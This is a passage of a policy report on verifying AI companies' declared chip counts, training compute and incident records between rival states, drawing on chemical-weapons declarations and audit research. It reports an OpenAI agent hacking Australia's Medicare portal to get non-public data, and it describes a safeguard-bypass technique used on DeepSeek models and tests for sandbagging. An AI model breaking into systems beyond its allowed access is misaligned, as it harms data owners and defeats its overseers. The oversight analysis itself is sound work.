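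Companies give regulators this information on the understanding that their trade secrets will be kept confidential, and the legislators were not thinking of exchanges with a rival power. A government might therefore have to ask the company's permission or forward only a total for several companies.

### Do penalties make an unchecked figure informative?

A figure can be worth having even if nobody checks it, provided that lying about it is expensive enough. Company accounts owe some of their credibility to this, as do tax returns. A company has a financial reason to tell the truth if:

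chance of being caught × penalty > gain from lying

Suppose the invented company could save $50 million by understating its training run, because this would avoid a delay to its next model. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If that were the only cost, the company would profit from the lie even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for supplying incorrect information on request. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. With a fine that large, lying would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above about 8%.

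Companies and their executives risk more than fines. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, which an executive may fear much more than a fine the company would pay. Customers and investors may also leave.

To see what this is worth to the rival state, imagine that the two countries have agreed on a cap for training runs. The rival's analysts think there is a 20% chance that the company broke the cap, and then they receive a figure below it. Assume that companies under the cap always report honestly. The analysts' new estimate depends on how many violators would lie:

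| Share of violators who would lie | Chance that the company broke the cap, given a figure below it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 2% |

An unchecked figure can be very informative if the penalty for lying deters the company, but is otherwise worthless. The penalty can deter only if somebody might discover the lie. Under pass-through reporting, the government office forwards the figure without checking it, so a whistleblower, a journalist, a foreign intelligence service or a later auditor would have to discover the lie.

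Penalties do little about honest mistakes. SB 53 exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to the company, but an engineer's wrong assumption about utilisation could then carry no penalty. Penalties also do little about vague terms, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company lied when it gave an opinion, such as calling an event "not serious".

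A penalty also covers only certain statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, which probably doesn't include a false chip count. The government should therefore name the penalty that applies to the figure instead of referring generally to "penalties under national law".

The most serious weakness for the rival is that the vouching government controls the penalty. That government can decline to prosecute, and if it wanted the false figure, the company has nothing to fear. The penalty therefore gives the rival reason to trust the company only as far as the rival already trusts the government to enforce it.

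A company's unchecked report that something went wrong is usually more credible than its unchecked report that nothing did, because a company rarely gains by inventing an incident that embarrasses it.

### The Medicare breach and the problem of completeness

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent in June 2026 shows how an unchecked report of "no serious incident" can be wrong. The agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

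OpenAI is an American company, so the United States would vouch for its incident record. If OpenAI had reported no incidents at the end of June, that would have been an honest mistake, and a penalty for lying would have made no difference. By the end of August, its security team had known about the breach for at least 19 days, and whether OpenAI still reported none would have depended on whether it considered the breach serious.

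Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor. Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably did not qualify. OpenAI could therefore have complied fully with the law, and the United States could have forwarded a truthful report of zero incidents, without the rival state learning that an AI agent had broken into a foreign government's system.

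*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, discusses whether a system should also collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A broader definition that included near misses would give the rival a better picture of how often models escape control. It would also give a company more events to find and classify, and so more that it could overlook.

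Legal deadlines offer less protection than they seem to, because they usually run from discovery. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI discovered the breach that day and SB 53 had applied, a report on 27 August, 69 days after the event, would have been on time. An internal procedure does not guarantee speed either. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had formal incident response plans with thresholds for escalation, but it took at least 29 days after documenting the breach to notify the Australian agency.

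Staff at Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it until 19 September. If Australia's foreign ministry had declared on 16 September that the government knew of no such incident, the declaration would have been wrong. Before forwarding a nil return, a government therefore has to ask its own agencies as well as the companies.

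Australia now plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Such a rule could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would do less to shorten the 54 days before that. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review, and how long such a delay lasts depends on how often and how thoroughly a company searches its logs.

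## Checking a company's figure on paper

A government that wants more than a company's word can ask for the documents behind the figure. This review is fairly cheap because nobody has to inspect a data centre or test a model. A few analysts could probably review one company's figures within weeks, and would spend much of that time waiting for replies.

### From the form to the arithmetic

The reviewer starts by checking the form. Every figure needs a unit, a date or period, and the name of someone at the company who is responsible for it. The company should have to write "none" instead of leaving a box empty.

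The reviewer then checks whether the company and the government mean the same thing by the words on the form. The invented company reports that it "holds" 100,000 accelerators, which may or may not include chips still in their boxes. Units can cause larger errors. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit numbers. If an engineer combined the data sheet's 8-bit peak speed with a utilisation measured at 16-bit, the training figure would be about twice as large as it should be.

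After that comes the arithmetic. The chip figure is easy, since 1,000 racks of 100 chips make 100,000. For the training run, 100,000 chips working at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second between them, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds:

4 × 10^19 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The declared figure passes, but this shows only that it follows from the company's own inputs. The multiplication would also have worked if the company had made up the 40%.

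It is more informative to reach the same number by another route. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Suppose the company's technical documentation gives 1.3 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.3 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^13 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

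The two methods agree. If the documentation had given 60 trillion tokens, the result would have been 4.7 × 10^26, and the chips could have done that much computation in 90 days only at 60% utilisation. The reviewer would then have had a specific question to ask the company. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company wrote both sets of documents.

### What the chips did for the rest of the year

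The declared run took 90 days. The declaration doesn't cover the other 275 days of the year, when the same chips could have done roughly three more runs of that size. Recomputing the declared figure won't reveal this gap, so the reviewer has to ask how the chips were used on those days.

If the 90-day run used all 100,000 chips, none were left to serve the company's customers. Any products that stayed online during the run must have used other chips, perhaps rented from a cloud provider. The company could then truthfully say it "holds" 100,000 chips while using many more. A reviewer can notice this on paper by comparing two of the declared figures.

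The natural step is to ask the company to account for the whole year in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip available for one day. The invented company had 36.5 million of them, and the declared run used 9 million. Suppose the company attributes another 25 million to customers, small experiments and repairs. Together with the declared run, these uses make up 93% of the total and leave 2.5 million chip-days. At training speed, that is enough for 8.6 × 10^25 operations, more than a quarter of the declared run, so an account that looks nearly complete can still leave room for a large model. The company could also easily hide a run under "customers", and ruling that out would require compute accounting inside the data centres, using machine records of what the chips did.

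### Last year's figure and other people's records

If the company also declared its chips last year, the reviewer can check whether the two figures are consistent. If it declared 60,000 chips then, and has since bought 45,000 and disposed of 5,000, it should now have 100,000. But if the supplier's credit notes show that the company returned 2,000 chips that are still in its asset register, the right total is 98,000. The reviewer is looking for changes that nobody can explain. A big change from one year to the next is not suspicious in itself, since AI companies often grow several-fold. A fall from a dozen serious incidents to none may only mean that the company has adopted a new definition of "serious".

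Records held by others are worth more, because the company would need somebody else's help to falsify them.

| Record | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers' sales | How many chips the company received | Misses chips bought through resellers or subsidiaries, and rented chips |
| Customs data | How many chips crossed the border | Chips often arrive inside servers, and domestically made chips do not appear |
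| Electricity bills | Whether a site is about the declared size, and how busy it was | Cannot separate training from serving customers |
| Audited accounts | Whether spending on equipment fits the number of chips | Prices vary, and leased chips may not appear as purchases |

A company's electricity bill can provide a rough check on the number of chips it declares. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the company's 100,000 declared chips would need 140 megawatts, or about 1,230 gigawatt-hours over a year of continuous use. If the utility billed the company for 1,400 gigawatt-hours, the excess could have powered about 14,000 undeclared chips. But if each chip drew 1.6 kilowatts, the declared chips would account for the whole bill. The bill could therefore expose a company that had declared only half its chips, but it would be a poor test for a gap of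 14%. Some AI data centres also generate power on site, which the utility's bill does not include.

Monthly electricity bills are more useful for the missing 275 days. If consumption fell by 80% when the declared run ended, most of the chips were idle, and the company could not have done three more runs on them. If consumption stayed high, the chips were busy, but the reviewer still doesn't know what they were being used for.

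The reviewer can compare the company's figure with its financial accounts, which an auditor has already checked more deeply for another purpose, giving reasonable assurance on them as a whole. Suppose the company reports 100,000 chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, they would cost $4 billion. If the accounts show $7 billion of such equipment, the company would need to explain the difference. To hide a second building full of chips from this check, it would have to mislead its investors too, or put the building in another firm's name.

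These records contain little information about incidents. The victim of an incident may hold its own records, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email, so asking the agency in August would not have helped.

### Chemical trade, declared twice

Governments have compared company data in this way for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Many of the chemicals that could go into them also have ordinary industrial uses, so the convention sorts the chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

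Chemical companies report their figures to a national authority, which adds them up and declares national totals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Britain's authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The law requires them to answer, and they file through a secure online database. Britain declared its 2024 activities on 18 March 2025, two weeks before the deadline. The OPCW (2026) counted 21 states that had something to declare and missed the same deadline.

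The OPCW can check international trade in a way that it can't check domestic production, because two governments declare the same shipment. Each state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to every other state during the year. The OPCW compares the two states' figures and treats a difference as a "transfer discrepancy" if it exceeds 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical or one tonne for a Schedule 2 chemical that states commonly trade, which is too large a difference to come from rounding.

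For 2019, states declared 817 transfers above the threshold, and 581 of them did not match, as the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) recounts. Reports by the OPCW (2018) and the OPCW (2025) give figures for an earlier and a later year:

| Year of trade | Declared transfers | Above the threshold | Did not match | Share that did not match | States involved |
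|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,803 | 767 | 517 | 67% | 85 |
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The share has hardly changed, although the OPCW has tried to reduce it. It persuaded the World Customs Organization to give the 33 most traded chemicals more specific customs codes from 2017, and the OPCW (2023) reported that the 2022 edition of the codes covered 47. The table counts transfers, not tonnes, so the mismatches may have become smaller without becoming rarer.

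The results for Schedule 1 are very different. States declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and for 28 of them both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. For 2016, both sides had declared all 13. There are far fewer such transfers, which must help, but states also have to notify the OPCW of each one separately, instead of working out a year's total afterwards from the records of hundreds of firms.

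### Why the two sides disagree

The OPCW asked states what had caused the discrepancies for 2015. According to its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017), they arose most often because states applied the agreed rules differently or collected their data in different ways. One authority may rely on companies' reports and another on customs data or import licences. Licences can overstate imports because a company may import less than it applied for.

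The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, last revised in 2022, describes many of the individual errors. In one example, an exporter declares 60 tonnes and the importer 60,000, because some countries use a comma where others use a decimal point. Officials also confuse diethyl phosphite with dimethyl phosphite, and enter trade with Switzerland under the country code for Swaziland. A ship that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a mismatch in both years, although both governments have reported correctly.

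Misapplied thresholds cause less obvious discrepancies. In an example from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, two states require reports only from traders that individually exceed the one-tonne threshold, although it applies to the national total. The exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state 2.6 tonnes, because the exporting state's total omits exports by traders below the threshold.

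Another of the OPCW's examples shows how states resolve a discrepancy. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine to State B. It also exported 11 tonnes of triethanolamine, which it may declare as "less than 30 tonnes". State B declares that it imported 20 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and 32 tonnes of triethanolamine. The OPCW notifies both states of the 35-tonne discrepancy in methyldiethanolamine. State A checks its records and finds that 20 tonnes of what it had called methyldiethanolamine was triethanolamine.

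| Chemical | A's exports as first declared | A's exports after correction | B's imports | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 tonnes | 35 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Triethanolamine | Less than 30 tonnes | 31 tonnes | 32 tonnes | 1 tonne |

Both differences are now below 30 tonnes, so the OPCW no longer counts either as a discrepancy. Nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes, and no explanation is required.

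The OPCW recommends that a state with a discrepancy first check its own sums, then compare them with customs or licensing data, go back to the companies, and finally talk to the other state. This last step can fail because some countries' confidentiality laws forbid them to share trade data with another government. A state that finds no error can answer that it has not identified the cause, which confirms its original figure and leaves the mismatch unresolved.

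### What this means for AI declarations

Most of these mismatches are probably not caused by lying. The evidence for this comes largely from the states themselves, which would be unlikely to admit to hiding something. Still, it is unlikely that 89 states were all concealing trade in industrial chemicals, and the errors described in the OPCW's guidance are the kind that busy offices make. A government comparing AI figures for the first time should expect many mismatches and not treat the first one as proof of cheating.

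Honest errors also make deliberate ones harder to identify. Suppose that a state deliberately falsifies 1% of its figures, that every false figure produces a mismatch, and that 70% of the honest figures produce one too. A given mismatch then has only a 1.4% chance of being deliberate, so the rival learns almost nothing from finding one. If the two states could reduce honest mismatches to 5%, the chance would rise to about 17%, which would justify an awkward question. This is the best reason to agree on definitions before the first exchange.

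Most of the chemical errors have close equivalents in AI. Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips have names that differ by one zero, but the H200 is several times as fast. Chips that leave a factory in December may reach a data centre in January, so the two states have to decide whether dispatch or arrival counts. If a reporting threshold exempted firms with fewer than 1,000 chips, 40 firms with 900 each would leave 36,000 chips out of the national total. A government could avoid this by collecting figures from every firm and applying any threshold only to the total, though this would place some burden on small firms. Britain has no minimum for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

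Chip shipments are best suited to this kind of check because the seller and the buyer both record them, and two customs authorities may also do so if the chips cross a border. The Schedule 1 results suggest that having both sides report each large shipment as it happens would work better than comparing annual totals. Such a system would miss smuggled chips, and it would cover a shrinking share of China's supply as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips.

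When a company trains a model on its own chips, there is no second party whose records can be compared with the company's. If the company rents the chips, the cloud provider will have its own record of how many it supplied and for how long, but not necessarily of what ran on them. Test results also come from the company alone, unless an outside institute ran the test. The method that works for chemicals therefore works for the first of the invented company's three figures, but hardly at all for the other two.

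### What a reader of documents will miss

After a careful review, the government can tell its rival that the figure adds up and is consistent with the records it examined, which it should name, but it cannot say that the figure is true. The company writes most of the documents, so a reviewer who accepts them as genuine will catch a false figure only if the company has failed to make them consistent. If the company ran a second large model and recorded the time as customer traffic in its logs, its annual account and its letter to the government, the documents would agree and the review would miss the second model.

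Inspectors regularly find mistakes in declarations when they visit chemical plants. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024. After 108 of them, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and three visits were to plants that were subject to inspection only because of a declaration error. Most of these gaps may have been minor, since only 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. But they suggest that much can remain wrong in paperwork even when a company is legally required to report to an experienced authority.

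Syria is the most serious case. It declared its chemical weapons programme after joining the convention in 2013, and from 2014 an OPCW team worked through the gaps and contradictions in its submissions. The questioning led Syria to amend its declaration 20 times and admit to a production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six warfare agents, none of which it had declared before. Yet at the end of 2024, the OPCW had resolved only seven of 26 issues and still did not consider the declaration "accurate and complete". One question arose in November 2018, when on-site inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre. Six years later, Syria had still not provided the technical information needed to settle it.

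A persistent reader can learn a good deal from a dishonest state if that state has made mistakes in its declaration and the reader has the right to keep asking questions. The OPCW had that right in Syria. A rival state reading an AI declaration would have it only if the two governments had agreed to answer each other's questions.

Documents are the weakest evidence when a figure depends on judgement. A reviewer can confirm that the score in a company's test report matches the score in its test log, but not that the test was hard enough to reveal what the model can do. To support a claim of "no serious incident", the company might hand over an empty incident log, but the log would also be empty if nobody had been recording incidents.

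## Limited assurance from outside assessors

An outside assessor can rerun a company's test instead of only reading the report. The assessor then has evidence the company did not produce, and can give the model tasks the company did not expect. The assessor may also notice if the company chose an easy test or stopped before the model did anything alarming.

The assessor and the company first agree which model to test, for how long and with what access. The company then gives the assessor an interface to the model, sometimes with safety filters switched off to show what the model could do without them. The assessor gives the model hundreds of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, tries different ways of prompting it, and scores the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the company be allowed to correct factual errors in the report but not to influence its conclusions.

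A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in every 100 attempts. An assessor who makes 50 attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). After 300 attempts the chance falls to 5%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would still expect about 100 successes. A better prompt might also raise the success rate to one in five, and the assessor won't discover this by repeating a less effective one.

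Testing also goes wrong for ordinary reasons. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, and have switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. An assessor who misses the change will report results from a different model than the one the report names.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support. The levels differ mainly in how long the audit lasts, what the auditors may see and how much they take on trust. Levels 3 and 4 would involve continuous monitoring and come close to independent verification, so only levels 1 and 2 matter for limited assurance.

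The scale is meant to reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole company from correct findings about one part. An auditor might find the public chatbot well controlled and never see an internal version with broader permissions. Or the company might connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit, making the findings out of date. An audit of OpenAI's public models could easily have missed the internal agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

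| | Level 1 ("limited assurance") | Level 2 ("moderate assurance") |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months at least |
| Access to models | An interface to several versions of one system, with some safety filters switched off on request | A partial view of the inner workings of one or more systems, with all safeguards removable |
| Access to the company | Written statements, an organisation chart, a few interviews | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its chips, past incidents, interviews across departments |
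| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, and limited attempts to defeat the safeguards | Repeats of some of the company's tests, longer attacks, and checks for models that underperform on purpose |
| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice, cherry-picked test results |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled prompting, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
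| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots complete | Early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and the protection of trade secrets |

At level 1, auditors still rely heavily on what the company says, even for the figures a rival state would want. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about how a company uses its computing power largely on trust, because that use is technically difficult to track. A company could pass a level 1 audit after declaring half its true training compute. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit, and they warn that its conclusions go out of date quickly.

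The term "limited assurance" could confuse a recipient state. Accountants give limited assurance on a particular statement, such as a company's chip count, and can do so without using the company's AI model. A level 1 audit mostly examines how one AI system behaves, so the auditor could test it for weeks without seeing a chip.

Level 2 auditors use the company's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. In Brundage and colleagues' example, the auditors reproduced the company's own tests of a model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Repeating tests can expose a company that ran a test ten times and reported the most reassuring result. The auditors also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. But they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving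 them. For a declared figure, level 2 work would probably fall near the top of the wide range that accountants call limited assurance.

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because a $600,000 audit would add only 0.015% to the roughly $4 billion cost of the invented company's chips. Skilled assessors are harder to find than money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of only a few specialist organisations and government institutes that did this work. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

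### Assessments of real models

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, is a good example of level 1. METR tested the model through an interface in the weeks before its release and could read some of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, and METR relied partly on those answers. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, by copying itself and operating beyond human control, or by sabotaging AI developers. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication.

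The short duration, the interface access and the reliance on OpenAI's answers point to level 1. Yet "unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk" is a positive opinion, a form that accountants reserve for reasonable assurance. An official who read only the conclusion might think METR had investigated much more deeply than it could.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 without the developer's help. It compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so CAISI could download the models and run them on its own servers. When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind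 in performance, cost and security.

This assessment is hard to place on the scale. CAISI tested how particular models behaved and learned almost nothing about the company, which is typical of level 1 or less. But DeepSeek could not have tampered with the tests, because CAISI controlled the copies it tested. Any state can check a rival's open models this way without a declaration, but it can't do the same with closed models. Even with open weights, an analyst can find how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens the company trained it on, and so cannot calculate the training compute from the weights alone. China also had little reason to accept an American government office's verdict on a Chinese competitor.

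Some government testing produces a list of faults instead of an overall conclusion. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, which OpenAI used to make repairs. This access was closer to level 2, but the institute examined only one kind of safeguard and did not assess the company as a whole, so level 1 is the safer classification. A government could declare that an outside institute had found faults and that the company had acted on them, but not that the safeguards now worked.

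Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a team from METR deeper access, similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see this material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Two rival states would need a similar arrangement for the recipient of a declared figure to learn whether it is sound without receiving the trade secrets behind it.

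The new access could support level 2 work, but it is too early to assign a level because that depends on how long METR stays, what it examines and what it concludes. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The signatories, as listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. In December, the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI. Under the two-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

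- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the arrangements and receives the auditors' reports

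On 3 December, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each should also announce by that day how it will introduce its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then.

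Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. One company could hire a large team to test its controls for six months while another paid a consultant to interview its staff for a week, and both would have met the December deadline. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, notes that companies can also define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

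Neither the accord nor the December dates sets a level of assurance. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the controls, so an auditor who started work on 1 January might have no agreed standards to assess the controls against. The companies plan to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this, but the December commitment covers only internal ones.

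The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce them. If the companies keep to their dates, the United States could make the following claims to another state:

| When | What the United States could declare | What it could not declare on that basis |
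|---|---|---|
| Since 3 December 2026 | Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors. | All six have done so. |
| After 31 December 2026 | Each company has hired an auditor. | The auditors have found the controls effective. |
| After 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum internal standards for its controls. | The standards are adequate, or the same at every company. |
| After an auditor reports | The auditor reached a stated conclusion about the controls it examined. | Controls outside the audit's scope also work. |

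An auditor who started in early January and did only level 1 work could have a report ready in February. Level 2 work would take until at least the spring. Neither would necessarily help with a declaration of chips or training compute, because the accord's auditors are to assess safety controls, not the quantities a rival might ask for. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, so a statement about "American AI companies" would be too broad.

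### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how badly this can work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside firm measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

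- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians measured some of the same pollution again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If all the violations that auditors reported were real, more than half of the clean reports (52 of every 93) were wrong. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

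Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false readings. Under the old system, "audited" meant that a qualified person had visited the plant and signed a report, but the regulator could learn very little from the signature.

The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the repeat checks together, so the experiment does not prove that payment alone made the difference. AI assessors may also care more about their reputations than local pollution auditors did, since only a few organisations do this work and other researchers read their reports closely. But a judgement that a model is "unlikely" to be dangerous is easier to soften and harder for anyone else to disprove than a pollution reading, which is a simple number that a second technician can check.

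This problem has also arisen at large, well-known firms. Brundage and colleagues recall that Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the American energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose from a dispute with Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped to design.

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. The first condition would have ruled out Andersen's consulting. The second is necessary but might not have helped much in Gujarat, where auditors could earn a fixed fee and still fear that an honest report would lose them next year's contract.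 AI companies have more leverage still, because they decide how much access an assessor gets.

A vouching government could copy most of the Gujarat reforms by charging the companies a levy, choosing the assessors itself and having a government institute repeat some of the tests. This would make a company's figures more reliable for the government, but the rival would still have to consider whether the government wanted an honest answer. At a minimum, the government should tell the rival who chose and paid the assessor, since two figures with the same stated level of assurance may deserve very different degrees of trust depending on who did so.

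### Limited assurance on the invented company

Suppose the government appoints an assurer to give limited assurance on each of the invented company's three figures. The chip count is the easiest to check. The assurer picks 30 of the 1,000 racks at random, visits them before the company has time to move chips, and counts the chips in them.

With this check, limited assurance protects much better against a large overstatement than a small one. If the 2,000 returned chips still in the asset register left 20 racks empty, an assurer who visits 30 racks has only a 46% chance of finding an empty one. The assurer would have to visit about 140 racks to raise that chance to 95%. If 200 racks were empty, 30 visits would almost certainly be enough to find one.

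Visits to declared racks cannot reveal chips in a second building. To check for those, the assurer would probably rely on managers' answers and the same electricity and spending records that a documentary review uses, and would look no further if these were plausible.

For the training run, the assurer could select five of the 90 days and ask for their machine logs. If the chips ran at 38% to 42% of their peak speed on those days, the declared utilisation of 40% looks reasonable. If the logs showed 30%, the assurer would have to investigate, because the declared figure would be a third too high. This check would catch a guessed utilisation figure but not altered logs. The assurer could report that nothing suggested a material error in the figure for this run, but should not extend that conclusion to the claim that the run was the company's largest.

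Even after the two governments have agreed on what "serious" means, "no serious incident" is the hardest of the three to assure, because random sampling works badly for rare events. If the company's AI agents completed a billion tasks during the year and broke into an outside system during one of them, an assurer who read 10,000 task records at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the break-in. The assurer would do better to search all the records for signs of trouble, such as connections to systems the agents had no reason to contact.

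The assurer can also test the company's ability to notice incidents. With the agreement of a few senior managers, the assurer could stage 20 harmless break-ins on dummy systems and see how many the company's monitoring staff report. If they report 19, an empty incident log is fairly good evidence that few similar break-ins occurred while the monitoring worked this well. If they report only eight, the empty log is very weak evidence of that.

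## Independent verification of a company's signed figure

An independently verified attestation relies on evidence the company does not control. An audit firm that gets delivery records directly from the chip supplier and counts the chips in racks it chose itself could estimate the hypothetical company's total even if the company had no asset register.

Every assurer needs some cooperation from the company, because the company controls access to the data centre. The company can refuse access, but it should not be able to influence what the assurer finds. If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it.

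The signature makes a named officer responsible for the figure, and it can also make later changes to the underlying records detectable. Along with the figure, the company can sign a "hash" of its training logs, which is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single digit in the logs would change the hash. The company can keep the logs secret at first, and an assurer who reads them a year later can confirm that nobody has altered them since the signing. The assurer cannot tell from the hash whether the logs were true when the company signed it.

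### Independence from the company and from the government

An assurer can be independent of the company without being independent of the government that vouches for the figure.

| Assurer | Independent of the company? | Independent of the vouching government? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firm that the company chose and pays | Doubtful | Only if the government cannot put pressure on the firm |
| The vouching government's inspectors | Usually | No |
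| Foreign firm that the recipient state hired | Yes | Mostly, though the government controls entry to the country |
| International inspectorate | Yes | Yes, if the government cannot pick the inspectors |
| The recipient state's inspectors | Yes | Yes, but other countries may doubt their findings |

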